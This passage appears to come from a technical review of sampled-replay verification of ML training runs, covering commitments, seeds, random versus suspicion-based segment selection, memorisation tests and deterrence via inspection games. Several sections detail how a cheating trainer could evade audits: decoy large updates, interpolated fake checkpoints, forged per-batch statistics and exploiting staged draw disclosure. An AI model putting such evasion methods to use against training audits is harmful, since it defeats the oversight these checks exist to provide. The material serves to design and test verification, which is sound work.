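Cryptographic proofs could in theory avoid this overhead. *Computationally Sound Proofs* shows that every computation has a short certificate of its correctness, given a random oracle (an idealised hash function whose outputs are perfectly random). The certificate relies on Merkle trees and on probabilistically checkable proofs, which re-encode a computation so that any error shows up in many places and a few random checks find it. An ordinary training record doesn't spread errors this way, so a few random checks would probably miss one fabricated segment among thousands. Choi and colleagues considered cryptographic proofs of training and rejected them as far too slow in practice.

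A cheater can also retry openly, because SciCheck allows the scientist to post another candidate after a rejection. With ten draws, a run that is one-tenth fabricated passes 35 per cent of the time, so a cheater who submits three such runs has a 72 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted. SciCheck's ledger keeps every attempt with its verdict, so readers have reason to distrust a success that follows two failures. If an inspector forgets earlier failures, the cheater gains almost the same advantage as from computing the draw himself, though retrying takes longer.

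### Draws disclosed while training continues

In the schemes described so far, the trainer commits to the finished run before the draw. In SciCheck, the scientist instead posts a root for each epoch's checkpoints when that epoch ends, learns which of them the verifier has drawn, and deletes the rest to save storage. The total number of draws is fixed in advance, and the experiments used ten.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that once all ten draws have appeared under this arrangement, the scientist knows that nobody will check the rest of the run and can fabricate it without risk. The last of ten random draws falls on average about 91 per cent of the way through the run, which leaves roughly the final 9 per cent unguarded.

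Suppose a trainer wants to skip the last tenth of a run and fabricate the record for it, and ten segments are drawn for replay. If the trainer must decide before seeing any draws, it has a 35 per cent chance of escaping and a 65 per cent chance of being caught. If it can watch the draws, it can wait until 90 per cent of the run is over. In 35 per cent of cases, all ten draws have come up by then, and it stops training. In the other 65 per cent, it finishes the run honestly and passes. Its chance of getting away with the fabrication is the same, but it no longer risks being caught.

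Partial information helps a cheater too. If nine of the ten draws have appeared by the halfway point, only one remains for the second half. A trainer who then fabricates a fifth of the second half, or a tenth of the whole run, has only a 20 per cent chance of getting caught. Nguyen and colleagues could not have found this weakness in their experiments, because they drew all the segments at the start of each run, did not implement the ledger, and tested only cheaters who ignored the draws.

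The inspector can hold back all the draws until the trainer has committed to the last segment, but the trainer then has to store every checkpoint until the end. Nguyen and colleagues suggest instead choosing each segment independently with the same probability $r$. For an average of $k$ draws from $N$ segments, the inspector sets $r = k/N$. The inspector decides whether to replay a segment only after the trainer has committed to it. Earlier decisions reveal nothing about later ones, so the trainer never knows that the rest of the run will go unchecked.

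The chance of a miss is easy to derive. Each fabricated segment escapes selection with probability $1-r$. The selections are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and all $d$ fabricated segments escape with probability

$$(1-r)^d$$

The trainer can't improve its chance of escape by watching the draws, because each further fabrication multiplies that chance by $1-r$, whatever the earlier draws were. With $r$ at 1 per cent, the chance of escape after $d$ fabrications is $0.99^d$, as in Liu and Sharma's system.

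Independent selection requires slightly more replay to achieve the same detection probability. In a run of 1,000 segments with 100 of them false, $r = 2.9$ per cent gives an average of 29 draws and a miss probability of 5.3 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent from the basic formula. The number of replays also varies, usually between 19 and 39 in this case, so the inspector cannot know the workload in advance. This variation matters more in very short runs. With an average of one draw from the 18-segment GPT-2 run of Choi and colleagues, the inspector would have a 36 per cent chance of selecting no segment at all. Such a run needs a fixed number of draws, made after the trainer has committed to the whole record.

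Even with independent selection, staged deletion also prevents the inspector from replaying more of an epoch if doubts arise later, because the trainer has already deleted the unselected checkpoints. Cankaya's inspectors can return to old records only because the owner keeps the data.

### Joining the segments into one run

Successful replays are weak evidence about the submitted model unless the segments form one continuous run that ends in that model. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that SciCheck, as described, does not require this. A scientist could therefore train a harmless model honestly, commit to all its segments, and then submit a different model. Even replaying every segment would not reveal the switch, because each one would pass.

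The inspector can close this gap without any replay by checking that the declared end of each segment is identical to the declared start of the next, and that the end of the last segment is identical to the submitted model. The hashes should match exactly, since the trainer is supposed to have saved the same checkpoint in both places. For a run of 1,000 segments, this means comparing about a thousand pairs of short strings. A simpler design would have the trainer commit to each checkpoint once and define a segment as the training between two neighbouring checkpoints. The segments then join up automatically, provided the last checkpoint of one epoch is also the first of the next. Choi and colleagues make the comparison with the submitted model the first step of their combined protocol.

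The link between consecutive segments has to include the optimizer state as well as the weights. SciCheck records the optimizer state at the start of a segment but only the weights at the end, and the check that Nguyen and colleagues propose compares only weights. With the Adam optimizer, a trainer who is free to invent the running averages at the start of a segment can choose them to push the weights almost anywhere in the first few steps. The replay would start from the same invented averages and reproduce the jump. To prevent this, the inspector should also compare the optimizer state at the end of each replay with the one declared for the start of the next segment.

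With these links in place, a trainer who wants to switch models has to fabricate at least one segment to connect the two runs. Replay can detect this only if the sample includes a fabricated segment.

### Committing to the data order and random seed

The commitments discussed so far are made after some or all of the training. They stop the trainer from changing the record later, but the record might already be false in a way that replay does not reveal. The trainer might have designed a second training run that leads to the same model. In the crudest version, the trainer declares the finished weights as the "random" starting point, so hardly any training is needed. A more careful trainer picks starting weights that look random but are close to the finished weights. It can also create or reorder training examples so that each update moves the weights in the direction it wants. All of these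 segments replay correctly because the declared computation produces the declared result.

To prevent this, Choi and colleagues take away the trainer's freedom to choose the starting weights and the data order. The trainer hashes every example in the dataset, strings the hashes together, adds a number of its own and hashes the result:

$$\text{seed} = H\big(H(d_1)\,\|\,H(d_2)\,\|\cdots\|\,H(d_a)\,\|\,\text{number}\big)$$

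Here $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the training examples. A public random number generator turns the seed into the initial weights and the order in which training uses the examples. The inspector can repeat this calculation from the hashes alone, without seeing the data, and reject the record if its initial weights or order differ from the result.

Changing one character in one example changes the seed, and therefore the starting weights and the order of all the examples. The trainer can't calculate the starting weights until the dataset is complete, so it can't tailor an example to produce a particular update, and no clock or witness is needed to show that the data came first. Shavit proposed a related scheme that does rely on a witness. The trainer commits to the settings and batches at the start, and the chips' firmware logs the hash, which proves that the commitment is older than any weights the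 chips record later.

The trainer's own 32-bit number lets it run several experiments on the same data. It also allows about 4.3 billion retries, which would make a draw of 29 segments useless as a check. Choi and colleagues argue that the retries hardly matter here, because the trainer would need to find a random start from which honest training on the false dataset happens to end at the existing model, and such a start is vastly rarer than a lucky sample.

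Choi and colleagues base their argument on a symmetry of neural networks. The neurons within a layer have no natural order, so swapping two of them along with their connections rearranges the weights without changing the network's behaviour. A layer of 100 neurons has about $10^{158}$ such arrangements. The usual random starting weights are equally likely to be in any of them, so training is equally likely to end in any of them, and the chance of ending near a particular one is minute. They call this argument informal. It assumes that the arrangements lie far apart, which they did not prove, and it fails for simple linear models, where training ends in nearly the same place from any start. They also cannot rule out examples that push the weights in a chosen direction whatever the current weights are, although nobody has published a way to make such examples.

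A known seed also stops a trainer from splitting one long run into several short ones to stay under a legal limit on training compute. Shavit notes that the trainer could otherwise declare the final weights of each part as the "initial weights" of the next. If every run must start from weights that a public generator produces from a short seed, the second part fails verification immediately.

The scheme requires the dataset to exist before training begins. When data arrive in large batches, Choi and colleagues have the trainer compute a new seed for each batch, which works as long as a batch is too big for the trainer to try every useful order. This method does not work for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its own data during training. Shavit encountered the same problem, and neither he nor Choi and colleagues offer a solution. Developers now use reinforcement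 learning extensively in the later stages of training language models. In those stages, a trainer can still commit to the record before the draw, but the inspector has no comparable assurance that the trainer did not construct the data to fit the result.

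## Random selection or selection by suspicion

A trainer who joins two unrelated runs needs to fabricate only one segment, and a random sample will probably miss it. But that segment may well look odd, because the weights have to jump from one run's checkpoint to the other's. An inspector who compares all the checkpoints before choosing which segments to replay could find the jump and choose that segment. However, a trainer who knows what the inspector looks for can make the false segments look ordinary.

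### Replaying the largest changes

Jia and colleagues proposed that the inspector measure how far the weights moved in each segment and replay the few segments in each epoch where they moved furthest. Choosing the segments takes hardly any compute, because the inspector only has to subtract stored weights from each other.

They expected forged records to contain unusually large changes. Honest updates tend to be small, since a large one can overshoot its target. A forger who wants to do less work than the real trainer has to make larger updates, for example by training for a few epochs at a high learning rate or by jumping straight to the desired weights.

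Jia and colleagues tested this by simulating a thief who has stolen a finished model but has no training record for it. The thief trains a fresh network for a while, presents the stolen weights as the next checkpoint, and then trains those for one more epoch. Everything in this record is genuine except the jump to the stolen weights. The test used two image-classifying networks, each trained for 200 epochs of 390 steps with a checkpoint after every step. The jump was far larger than any genuine update, and about as large as the distance between two independently trained models.

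Replaying only the largest change in each epoch, 200 steps out of 78,000, would therefore expose the thief. An inspector who replayed 200 random steps instead would have a 1 in 390 chance of finding the jump.

### Cheap tests on every segment

Choi and colleagues extended this approach with tests that need no retraining and can therefore cover the whole run. The inspector replays any segment that fails a test. One test compares each weight change with those of neighbouring segments, and another checks for sudden breaks in validation loss (the model's loss on data kept out of training). The new tests use memorisation, which is a network's tendency to do slightly better on examples it has just trained on than on similar examples it has never seen.

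To test a segment for memorisation, the inspector proceeds as follows:

1. The inspector picks a random 1 per cent of the examples that the trainer declared for the segment, and a similar number of validation examples. The random seed that Choi and colleagues derive from the dataset also decides which examples to hold out, so the trainer can't choose them.
2. The inspector runs the checkpoint at the end of the segment on both groups and records the losses. The memorisation of an example $d$ by weights $W$ is the average validation loss minus the loss on that example:

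$$M(d,W) = \text{average validation loss}(W) - L(d,W)$$

3. The inspector does the same with the checkpoint at the start of the segment and subtracts, which gives the rise in memorisation during the segment.
4. The inspector compares this rise with the rise for examples drawn from the whole run. If the declared data had nothing to do with the segment, about half of its examples would lie above the median for the run. If the trainer really used them, clearly more than half should, and a standard statistical test shows whether the excess could be chance.

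In the 18-segment GPT-2 run, average memorisation of each segment's data peaked at the checkpoint directly after that segment and then slowly faded. The same pattern appeared in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published the exact order of the training data. The pattern was clearer in larger models. It was visible in the model with 1 billion weights even in a sample of 0.1 per cent of the data, but in the model with 70 million weights it had almost disappeared by the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

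A variant of the test estimates how much declared data the trainer left out. The inspector sets a threshold at the 10th percentile of the rise in memorisation among validation examples, then counts how many of the segment's declared examples fall below it. After honest training, very few do. Examples that the trainer skipped behave like validation examples, so about a tenth of them should fall below the threshold. If the trainer skipped half the segment's data, at least 5 per cent of the declared examples should therefore fall below it. Dividing the observed share by 10 per cent gives an upper limit on the fraction skipped.

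Choi and colleagues tried the tests on four kinds of false record, all built from GPT-2 runs:

| What the trainer did | Weight change | Memorisation tests |
|---|---|---|
| Joined two runs after the ninth checkpoint | Flagged | Flagged |
| Invented a series of checkpoints on a straight line between two real ones | Designed to avoid a large jump | Flagged |
| Added 50% more text, or 5% computer code, to one segment | Flagged | Missed |
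| Left out 5%, 50% or 95% of one segment's data | Not the test used | Flagged |

At the join, memorisation of earlier data stopped abruptly, because the second model had never seen the data declared for the first. The invented checkpoints were meant to defeat the weight-change test by dividing one big jump into several small ones. The cheater could also position them to make the validation loss look smooth. But the weights had not learned the data declared for those segments, and a 1 per cent sample was enough to show this. A Pythia model with 1 billion weights gave the same result.

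The test for missing data distinguished honest segments from those with as little as 5 per cent of the data left out. It puts an upper limit on how much data the trainer could have skipped, and this limit was tight for Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion weights, but not for the one with 70 million. Because the test gives only a limit, Choi and colleagues treat a high value as a reason to replay the segment rather than as proof that data was skipped.

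Additions are harder to find because the weight change is the only sign of them. In the 70-million-weight Pythia model, adding about 3 per cent more text to a segment in the middle of the run caused a visible spike in the weight change. Choi and colleagues' tests would miss modest additions confined to a few segments and small direct edits to the weights. A trainer might also hide a large change by secretly lowering the learning rate for a while. A trainer can avoid the spike by leaving out as much data as it adds, although the test for missing data might then flag the segment.

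These tests take about 1.3 per cent of the original training compute. For each segment, the inspector computes losses on four samples: the segment's own data at the starting checkpoint, its own data at the ending checkpoint, validation data, and data from the whole run. Each sample is 1 per cent of a segment, and computing a loss takes about a third of the work of training on the same example, so the total is $4 \times 1\% \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.3\%$. This excludes replays, each of which would take more than four times as much compute in the 18-segment run. The tests also require access to every checkpoint, whereas random selection requires only the checkpoints for the segments drawn.

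### What a known rule gives away

The trainer has the checkpoints and the data, so it can run all these tests before it commits to the record. If a false segment stands out, the trainer can rework it and test again.

The largest-change rule is particularly easy to prepare for. Jia and colleagues pointed out that a trainer who knows how many changes the inspector replays can honestly compute that many large updates in each epoch by turning up the learning rate. The inspector then replays only these decoys. If the inspector replays the five largest changes in each of 200 epochs, the trainer has to compute only 1,000 of the 78,000 steps honestly. It can fabricate the other 77,000 without any risk from replay, provided none of them moves the weights further than the decoys. Replaying 1,000 randomly chosen steps would have a 95 per cent chance of catching a trainer who fabricated just 0.3 per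 cent of the 78,000.

Jia and colleagues suggested replaying more of the large changes, adding some random ones, or periodically checking the model's performance, which wild updates would probably damage. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) later confirmed that a cheater can defeat the original scheme, according to Choi and colleagues.

The largest-change rule also misses segments in which the weights move too little. In the fabrications that Nguyen and colleagues tested, each invented segment started and ended with identical weights. The rule would rank these segments last, although a change of exactly zero is at least as suspicious as a large one. Comparing each segment's change with those of neighbouring segments, as Choi and colleagues do, would flag them.

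Evading several tests at once is harder. A trainer who has invented checkpoints between two real ones could briefly train each of them on the declared data to create the expected memorisation. Choi and colleagues note that this would move the weights further and might be detectable in the weight changes. They did not test this, so we can't tell from their experiments how much effort a determined cheater would need.

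An inspector could also keep the tests secret, which should help at first because the trainer can't prepare for a test it hasn't thought of. But a competent trainer will try the obvious tests anyway, and after every inspection it can learn something about the tests from the list of replayed segments. Random selection avoids this problem because even a trainer who knows everything about the method can't know which segments will be drawn.

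### Why uniform selection is best in the worst case

Provably, no selection rule does better than uniform random selection against a trainer who knows the rule, can fabricate any segments and finds them all equally useful. The proof is simplest when the trainer fabricates a single segment. Let $\pi_i$ be the chance that the inspector replays segment $i$. If the inspector replays $k$ of the $N$ segments, these chances add up to $k$, so their average is $k/N$. If some segments have a higher chance than that, others must have a lower one, and the trainer will fabricate one of those. The inspector can therefore guarantee a detection probability of $k/N$ only by giving every segment the same chance.

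The argument for several fabricated segments is similar. Take any sample of $k$ segments. There are $\binom{N}{d}$ ways to place $d$ fabrications in the run, and $\binom{N-k}{d}$ of them avoid the sample. The share of placements that escape is therefore

$$\frac{\binom{N-k}{d}}{\binom{N}{d}}$$

whichever $k$ segments the sample contains. Averaged over all placements, every selection rule therefore has the same chance of a miss. If a rule does better than this average against some placements, it must do worse against others, and a trainer who knows the rule will choose one of those. With uniform selection, the chance of a miss is the same for every placement and equals the average. No rule can do better in the worst case, because the worst placement is never better for the inspector than the average one.

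For random selection to work against several fabrications, every possible sample must be equally likely. Giving each segment the same chance isn't enough. Suppose an inspector picks a random starting point among the first four segments of a 1,000-segment run and replays every fourth segment from there. Each segment has a 25 per cent chance of selection. But if a trainer places ten fabrications four segments apart, the inspector finds either all of them or none, and detects the cheating only 25 per cent of the time. An ordinary random sample of 250 segments would detect it 94 per cent of the time.

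The proof assumes that the trainer can place fabrications anywhere without the inspector noticing. If false segments inevitably look different from genuine ones, selecting segments by that difference can detect them more often than a random draw. The case for selection by suspicion therefore depends on how well a cheating trainer can control what its record looks like.

### When some segments are worth more to a cheater

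An inspector may also have good reason to replay some segments more often because cheating there is more valuable to the trainer. This choice doesn't depend on how suspicious the segments look, so the trainer can't avoid the extra replays by disguising them.

In the simplest case, some segments are useless to a cheater. If ten fabrications must all lie in the second half of a 1,000-segment run, 129 random draws from that half give a 95 per cent chance of detecting at least one, compared with 258 draws from the whole run. But if the inspector is wrong and fabrication in the first half is useful, the trainer can fabricate segments there without any risk of detection.

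More generally, suppose that fabricating segment $i$ is worth $v_i$ to the trainer if it escapes notice. Leaving aside penalties, the trainer can expect to gain $v_i(1-\pi_i)$ from fabricating that segment alone. To make the trainer's best option as poor as possible, the inspector should equalise these gains. If one segment offered more than the others, moving a little of the replay budget to it would reduce the trainer's best result. The selection chances that achieve this are

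$$\pi_i = 1-\frac{c}{v_i}$$

for every segment worth more than $c$, and zero for the rest. The inspector sets $c$ so that the chances add up to the number of replays.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 segments are worth 3 units each and the other 900 are worth 1 unit each. With 258 replays, the inspector should give each valuable segment a 73.5 per cent chance of selection and each ordinary one a 20.5 per cent chance. The trainer can then expect to gain 0.795 units from fabricating a segment of either kind. Under uniform selection, it would fabricate a valuable segment and expect to gain 2.23 units. The weighting reduces the trainer's best expected gain by almost two thirds, but makes the inspector less likely to find a fabrication in an ordinary segment.

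The values are hard to estimate. Choi and colleagues' finding that memorisation fades suggests that late data may leave stronger traces in the finished model, but it is weak evidence of how much a cheater would gain by adding forbidden data late. If the values are little more than guesses, the inspector should probably stay close to uniform selection.

### Dividing the replays between suspicion and chance

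An inspector can combine the two methods by replaying the most suspicious segments and some random ones. Choi and colleagues do this in their full protocol because a trainer could slip extra data into every segment. That would raise all the weight changes together, so none would stand out, but one random replay would be enough to catch the extra data. They leave open how many random segments to add and how strict the tests should be.

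Dividing the replays in this way lowers the detection probability if the trainer can keep the fabricated segments out of the suspicious group. In the earlier run of 1,000 segments with ten fabricated, 258 random replays give 95 per cent detection. Suppose the inspector instead uses half of these replays on the 129 most suspicious segments, and the trainer has made sure that none of the ten is among them. Only the other 129 replays can then detect the fabrication. The detection probability falls to 75 per cent if the inspector draws them from all 1,000 segments, or to 80 per cent if the inspector draws them from the 871 not already chosen.

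Selection by suspicion causes this loss only if it leads the inspector away from the fabricated segments. A test unrelated to cheating does no harm, because the segments it flags are as good as random ones. If the inspector replays 129 flagged segments and 129 drawn at random from the rest, the detection probability is still 95 per cent. The loss occurs when the trainer knows the test and uses it to keep the fabricated segments from being flagged.

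If $h$ is the chance that the suspicious group contains at least one fabricated segment, and the inspector draws the rest at random from the remaining segments, the detection probability is

$$p = 1-(1-h)\,m$$

where $m$ is the chance that the random draws miss all ten. The table shows how the result depends on the division of the 258 replays:

| Replays chosen by suspicion | Detection if suspicion finds nothing | Hit rate $h$ needed to match uniform selection |
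|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | – |
| 26 | 94% | 23% |
| 64 | 90% | 49% |
| 129 | 80% | 75% |
| 194 | 56% | 89% |

The required hit rate is the chance that the same number of random draws would have found a fabricated segment. Choosing a tenth of the replays by suspicion is a worthwhile precaution, since it lowers the detection probability by less than two percentage points at worst. Choosing half of them this way makes sense only if the tests catch at least one of the ten fabrications more than three quarters of the time, even when the trainer tries to evade the tests.

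When there are fewer fabrications, suspicion can be much less reliable and still be useful. With only one false segment in the run, 258 random replays find it 25.8 per cent of the time. Spending half the replays on suspicious segments is worthwhile if those replays find it more than 12.9 per cent of the time. The overall detection probability ranges from 14.8 per cent if they never find it to 100 per cent if they always do. The tests are therefore most useful for cheating that is concentrated in a few segments, such as a join, where random sampling performs worst.

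An inspector who requires 95 per cent detection in the worst case can combine selection by suspicion with random selection. After replaying the 129 most suspicious segments, the inspector must replay 225 random ones from the rest, for a total of 354. That is 37 per cent more than uniform selection alone requires.

### How well suspicion has worked in tests

The best recent evidence comes from Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, who measured a mixed rule on real language models. A customer pays a provider to fine-tune a model, and the provider reports the loss and the size of the update at every step. It must commit to these reports before the draw. The auditor then gives each step a suspicion score

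$$a_i = \frac{|d_i-m_d|}{b_d}+\frac{|u_i-m_u|}{b_u}$$

where $d_i$ is the change in loss since the previous step and $u_i$ is the size of the update. The medians of these two quantities over the run are $m_d$ and $m_u$, and $b_d$ and $b_u$ measure how far they typically lie from the median. A step therefore scores highly if its loss changed unusually or its update was unusually large or small. The auditor makes 80 per cent of the draws at random from the 15 per cent of steps with the highest scores, and the remaining draws from all steps not yet selected.

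Xia and colleagues simulated two kinds of cheating in runs of 200 steps with a 7-billion-weight model, altering five steps in each run. In three runs, the provider secretly multiplied the learning rate by four at those steps. The suspicious group contained three of the five altered steps in each of these runs. The auditor would then need 19 draws to have a 90 per cent chance of selecting an altered step, compared with 74 under uniform selection.

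In three other runs, the provider skipped five updates, and the suspicious group contained none, one and none of them. The mixed rule would need 92, 33 and 92 draws, so it was better than uniform selection in only one run. One likely reason skipped updates don't stand out is that honest updates also shrink towards zero as the learning rate falls, so a change of zero is not far from the normal range.

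They also timed complete audits with a smaller model of 1.5 billion weights, trained for 100 steps:

| Cheating used to set the number of draws | Altered steps in the suspicious group | Uniform draws | Mixed draws | Change in median audit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate × 4 at five steps | 2 of 5 | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| Learning rate × 4 at ten steps | 5 of 10 | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| Five skipped updates | 0 of 5 | 37 | 46 | +38% |

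The first row shows that even a ranking that catches only two of five altered steps can save about half the time. Time isn't proportional to the number of draws, because loading the model takes time and some checks require replaying an extra stretch of training.

These savings are not yet available to a real auditor. Xia and colleagues chose the number of draws knowing which steps they had altered, and they acknowledge that choosing it without this knowledge remains to be done. If an auditor expected altered learning rates and made only 12 draws, but five updates had been skipped instead, the chance of drawing any of the five would be only about 11 per cent. The rule would assign ten of the draws to the suspicious group, which would contain none of them, leaving two draws that could find one.

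The provider also writes the reports that determine the scores, and it can smooth them so that nothing stands out. Replay exposes a false report, but only if the auditor selects that step or replays it on the way to another. In one complete audit of a 7-billion-weight model, the provider had reported an update size of zero where the true value was about 0.085. The auditor drew that step and rejected the record. Xia and colleagues have not yet tested the rule against a provider who adapts its reports to the scoring.

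Nguyen and colleagues show that a simple forgery of such reports can work well. In their setup, the scientist submits 15 or 16 statistics for every batch, including the loss and the size and spread of the gradients. For the part of the run that it skipped, the simulated cheater copied the statistics from its last real epoch and added a little noise. When given one fabricated run and one honest run, three anomaly detectors rated the fabricated one as more unusual at most 56 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

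The same statistics were better at revealing cheating that affected the whole run. For the particle-physics network, one detector rated runs with corrupted training labels as more unusual than honest ones 98 per cent of the time, and a simple check on the gradients caught every run in which the cheater reversed 30 per cent or more of their signs. But random selection would catch these cases anyway, because the first replay will fail. Nguyen and colleagues used the statistics to judge whole runs, not to choose segments, but it still seems unlikely that the same copied numbers would lead an inspector to the fabricated part.

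Choi and colleagues' tests are more promising in this respect, because the inspector calculates them from the checkpoints rather than from the trainer's reports. To evade them, a cheater has to produce weights that have memorised the declared data and moved by a plausible distance, which may take a lot of training.

To justify using half the replays on segments that look suspicious, an inspector would need trials in which skilled people who know the tests fabricate ten segments out of 1,000 and try to keep them off the list of suspects. The tests would have to find at least one of the ten in clearly more than 75 per cent of trials. Even if they succeeded every time, the inspector would need at least 11 independent trials, because a test with a true hit rate of 75 per cent would succeed ten times in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The models and training methods should also resemble those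 the inspector will meet, since memorisation varied so much between small and large models. None of the experiments by Jia, Choi, Nguyen, Xia and their colleagues included people trying to evade the tests in this way. Until someone runs these trials, it would be safer to choose most segments at random and use a small share of the replays on those that look wrong.

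## Whether a partial chance of detection is enough to deter

Most of the samples so far aim for a 95 per cent chance of catching a cheater, but a much lower chance may be enough to deter cheating. Ticket inspectors check only a small fraction of passengers, yet most people still buy a ticket, partly because the fine is many times the fare. If a trainer would also lose many times what it could gain by cheating, 23 replays may deter it as well as 299 would.

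### Covert cheaters and the deterrence factor

The idea of a covert cheater comes from *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007), a cryptography paper on how several parties can compute something from their private data without showing each other the data. Cryptographers had usually assumed either that everyone follows the procedure, which gives weak protection, or that some parties will do anything to break it, which takes a lot of computation to protect against. Aumann and Lindell thought many companies and governments fall in between, willing to cheat but deterred by the embarrassment and lost reputation of getting caught.

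A procedure has a deterrence factor of ε if it exposes any attempt to cheat with a probability of at least ε. In Aumann and Lindell's basic protocol, one party prepares two scrambled copies of the computation. The other party picks one at random, has it opened and checked, and uses the other copy. A false copy therefore has a 50 per cent chance of being exposed. If there are ten copies and nine are opened, the chance is 90 per cent. The two-copy version takes only about twice the work of a protocol that relies on everyone following the rules.

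In sampled replay, the deterrence factor is the probability $p$ of detecting the smallest fabrication that a trainer would find worthwhile. Ten sampled segments have a 65 per cent chance of detecting a fabrication that covers a tenth of the run, but only a 10 per cent chance if it covers a hundredth.

### When cheating stops paying

Let $G$ be what the trainer gains from undetected cheating, compared with honest training, and $L$ what it loses if the inspector catches it. Assume for now that a caught trainer also forfeits the gain. The trainer can then expect

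$$(1-p)\,G - p\,L$$

from cheating. If it cares only about the average outcome, it has no reason to cheat when this is zero or less, which means

$$p \ge \frac{G}{G+L}$$

Suppose the trainer would fabricate 1 per cent of the segments. If the loss is four times the gain, a detection probability of 20 per cent is enough, and 23 random draws provide it. If the loss is only a quarter of the gain, the inspector needs 80 per cent, or 161 draws. A penalty 16 times smaller thus calls for seven times as many replays. Putting the sampling formula into the condition shows why the increase is so moderate:

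$$k \ge \frac{\ln(1+G/L)}{-\ln(1-s)}$$

The logarithm grows slowly, so even a penalty worth a hundredth of the gain needs only 460 draws.

All of this changes if a caught trainer keeps what it gained. In the longer journal version of their paper, Aumann and Lindell (2010) compare this to letting bank robbers keep the money after an arrest. Cheating then brings in $G$ for certain and costs $L$ with probability $p$, so the condition becomes $p \ge G/L$. The table gives the draws for both cases, again with 1 per cent of segments fabricated:

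| Loss if caught | Detection needed if the gain is forfeited | Draws | Detection needed if the gain is kept | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9G | 10% | 11 | 11% | 12 |
| 4G | 20% | 23 | 25% | 29 |
| 2G | 33% | 41 | 50% | 69 |
| G | 50% | 69 | 100% | nearly the whole run |
| G/4 | 80% | 161 | impossible | – |

A trainer could easily keep at least part of its gain. It still has the weights after a failed replay, and an order to delete them is hard to enforce because copies are easy to hide. It may also have used the model for months before the inspection. Cankaya notes that deterrence works only if the consequences arrive in time. If a caught trainer keeps a fraction $r$ of the gain, the condition is

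$$p \ge \frac{G}{L+(1-r)\,G}$$

The right-hand side exceeds 1 when $L$ is smaller than $rG$, so no amount of replay can deter a trainer whose penalty is less than what it gets to keep.

The gain usually depends on how much the trainer fabricates. Take a trainer that skips computation to save money. Fabricating the whole run would save $10 million, fabricating a tenth of it $1 million, and detection would cost $1 million on top of the lost savings. Ten random draws are enough to deter this trainer from fabrications of any size. At 1 per cent, for example, the condition requires 9.1 per cent detection and ten draws give 9.6 per cent. In general, if the gain is proportional to the fabricated share and the whole run is worth $g$, then $k = g/L$ draws, rounded up, are always enough, because

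$$(1-s)^k(1+ks) \le (1-s)^k(1+s)^k = (1-s^2)^k \le 1$$

and so the chance of a miss, $(1-s)^k$, never exceeds $1/(1+ks)$, which is at most $L/(L+gs)$.

This is an advantage over aiming for 95 per cent detection, which takes more and more draws as the fabricated share shrinks. But it holds only if small fabrications bring small gains. A trainer that joins two unrelated runs gets its full gain from one false segment. In a run of 1,000 segments, a 20 per cent chance of detecting that segment takes 200 draws, and an 80 per cent chance takes 800.

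### Why inspectors mix, and why they should announce it

The deterrence condition takes the detection probability as given, but replay takes compute, and an inspector who trusts the trainer to comply may be tempted to skip it. Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s. Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962) considers an inspector who must spread a limited number of inspections over a series of events, such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field that grew out of such work, which now covers auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring. It treats an inspection as a statistical test in which the other side may have tampered with the data.

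A small game illustrates the main results. The inspector loses 1 unit by inspecting and 10 units if cheating goes undetected. Inspection always exposes cheating. The trainer gains 1 unit from undetected cheating and loses 4 if caught.

| | Trainer complies | Trainer cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | inspector −1, trainer 0 | inspector −1, trainer −4 |
| Inspector does not inspect | inspector 0, trainer 0 | inspector −10, trainer +1 |

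No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the inspector always inspects, the trainer complies and the inspections are wasted. If the inspector then stops, the trainer cheats, and the inspector wants to start again. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, each with the probability that leaves the other indifferent. The trainer is indifferent when the inspector inspects with probability $x$ such that $(1-x)-4x=0$, so $x$ is 20 per cent. The inspector is indifferent when the trainer cheats 10 per cent of the time, because not inspecting then loses an average of $0.1 \times 10 = 1$ unit, the same loss as from inspecting. Undetected cheating therefore occurs in 8 per cent of runs.

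A harsher penalty doesn't reduce cheating in this game. If the trainer's loss rises from 4 to 9, the inspector inspects only 10 per cent of the time, but the trainer still cheats in 10 per cent of runs, because the cheating rate depends only on the inspector's payoffs.

The inspector can do much better by announcing an inspection rate in advance and sticking to it. At a rate of 21 per cent, cheating earns the trainer an average of $0.79 - 0.84 = -0.05$ units, so it complies. The inspector's average loss falls from 1 unit to 0.21. Avenhaus and colleagues call this leadership. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) extend it to inspections that can raise false alarms, and argue that under reasonable assumptions the inspected party will still comply with a procedure announced beforehand.

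The inspector announces the inspection rate but not the segments to be checked. Sticking to that rate is difficult because each inspection of a compliant trainer looks like wasted money. A public random beacon could help by determining which runs the inspector must check, so that anyone can see if the inspector skips one.

An inspector with many runs to check could detect a 1 per cent fabrication with a probability of 20 per cent either by replaying 23 segments of every run or by replaying 299 segments of about a fifth of the runs, chosen at random. The second plan takes an average of 63 replays per run, nearly three times as many, because each further segment replayed from the same run adds less to the chance of detection. Sampling every run lightly therefore takes less work, unless each inspection takes a lot of work to set up.

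Deterrence also depends on whether the trainer learns during the run that an inspection has been used. Von Stengel (2016) generalises Dresher's problem in *Recursive inspection games* and finds that if the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other side behaves legally as long as inspections remain. Suppose a run has two stages, the inspector has one inspection, and the trainer gains 1 unit from cheating once undetected and loses 1 if caught. After the first stage, the trainer learns whether the inspection has been used. If the inspector uses it in the first stage with probability $x$, the trainer can expect $1-2x$ from cheating at once. If the trainer waits and cheats only when the inspection is gone, it can expect $x$. The inspector's best choice is $x = 1/3$, which still leaves the trainer an expected gain of a third of a unit. If the trainer learned nothing until both stages were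 over, $x = 1/2$ would reduce that gain to zero. SciCheck has the same weakness when it reveals a fixed number of draws during training.

### Cheating more than once

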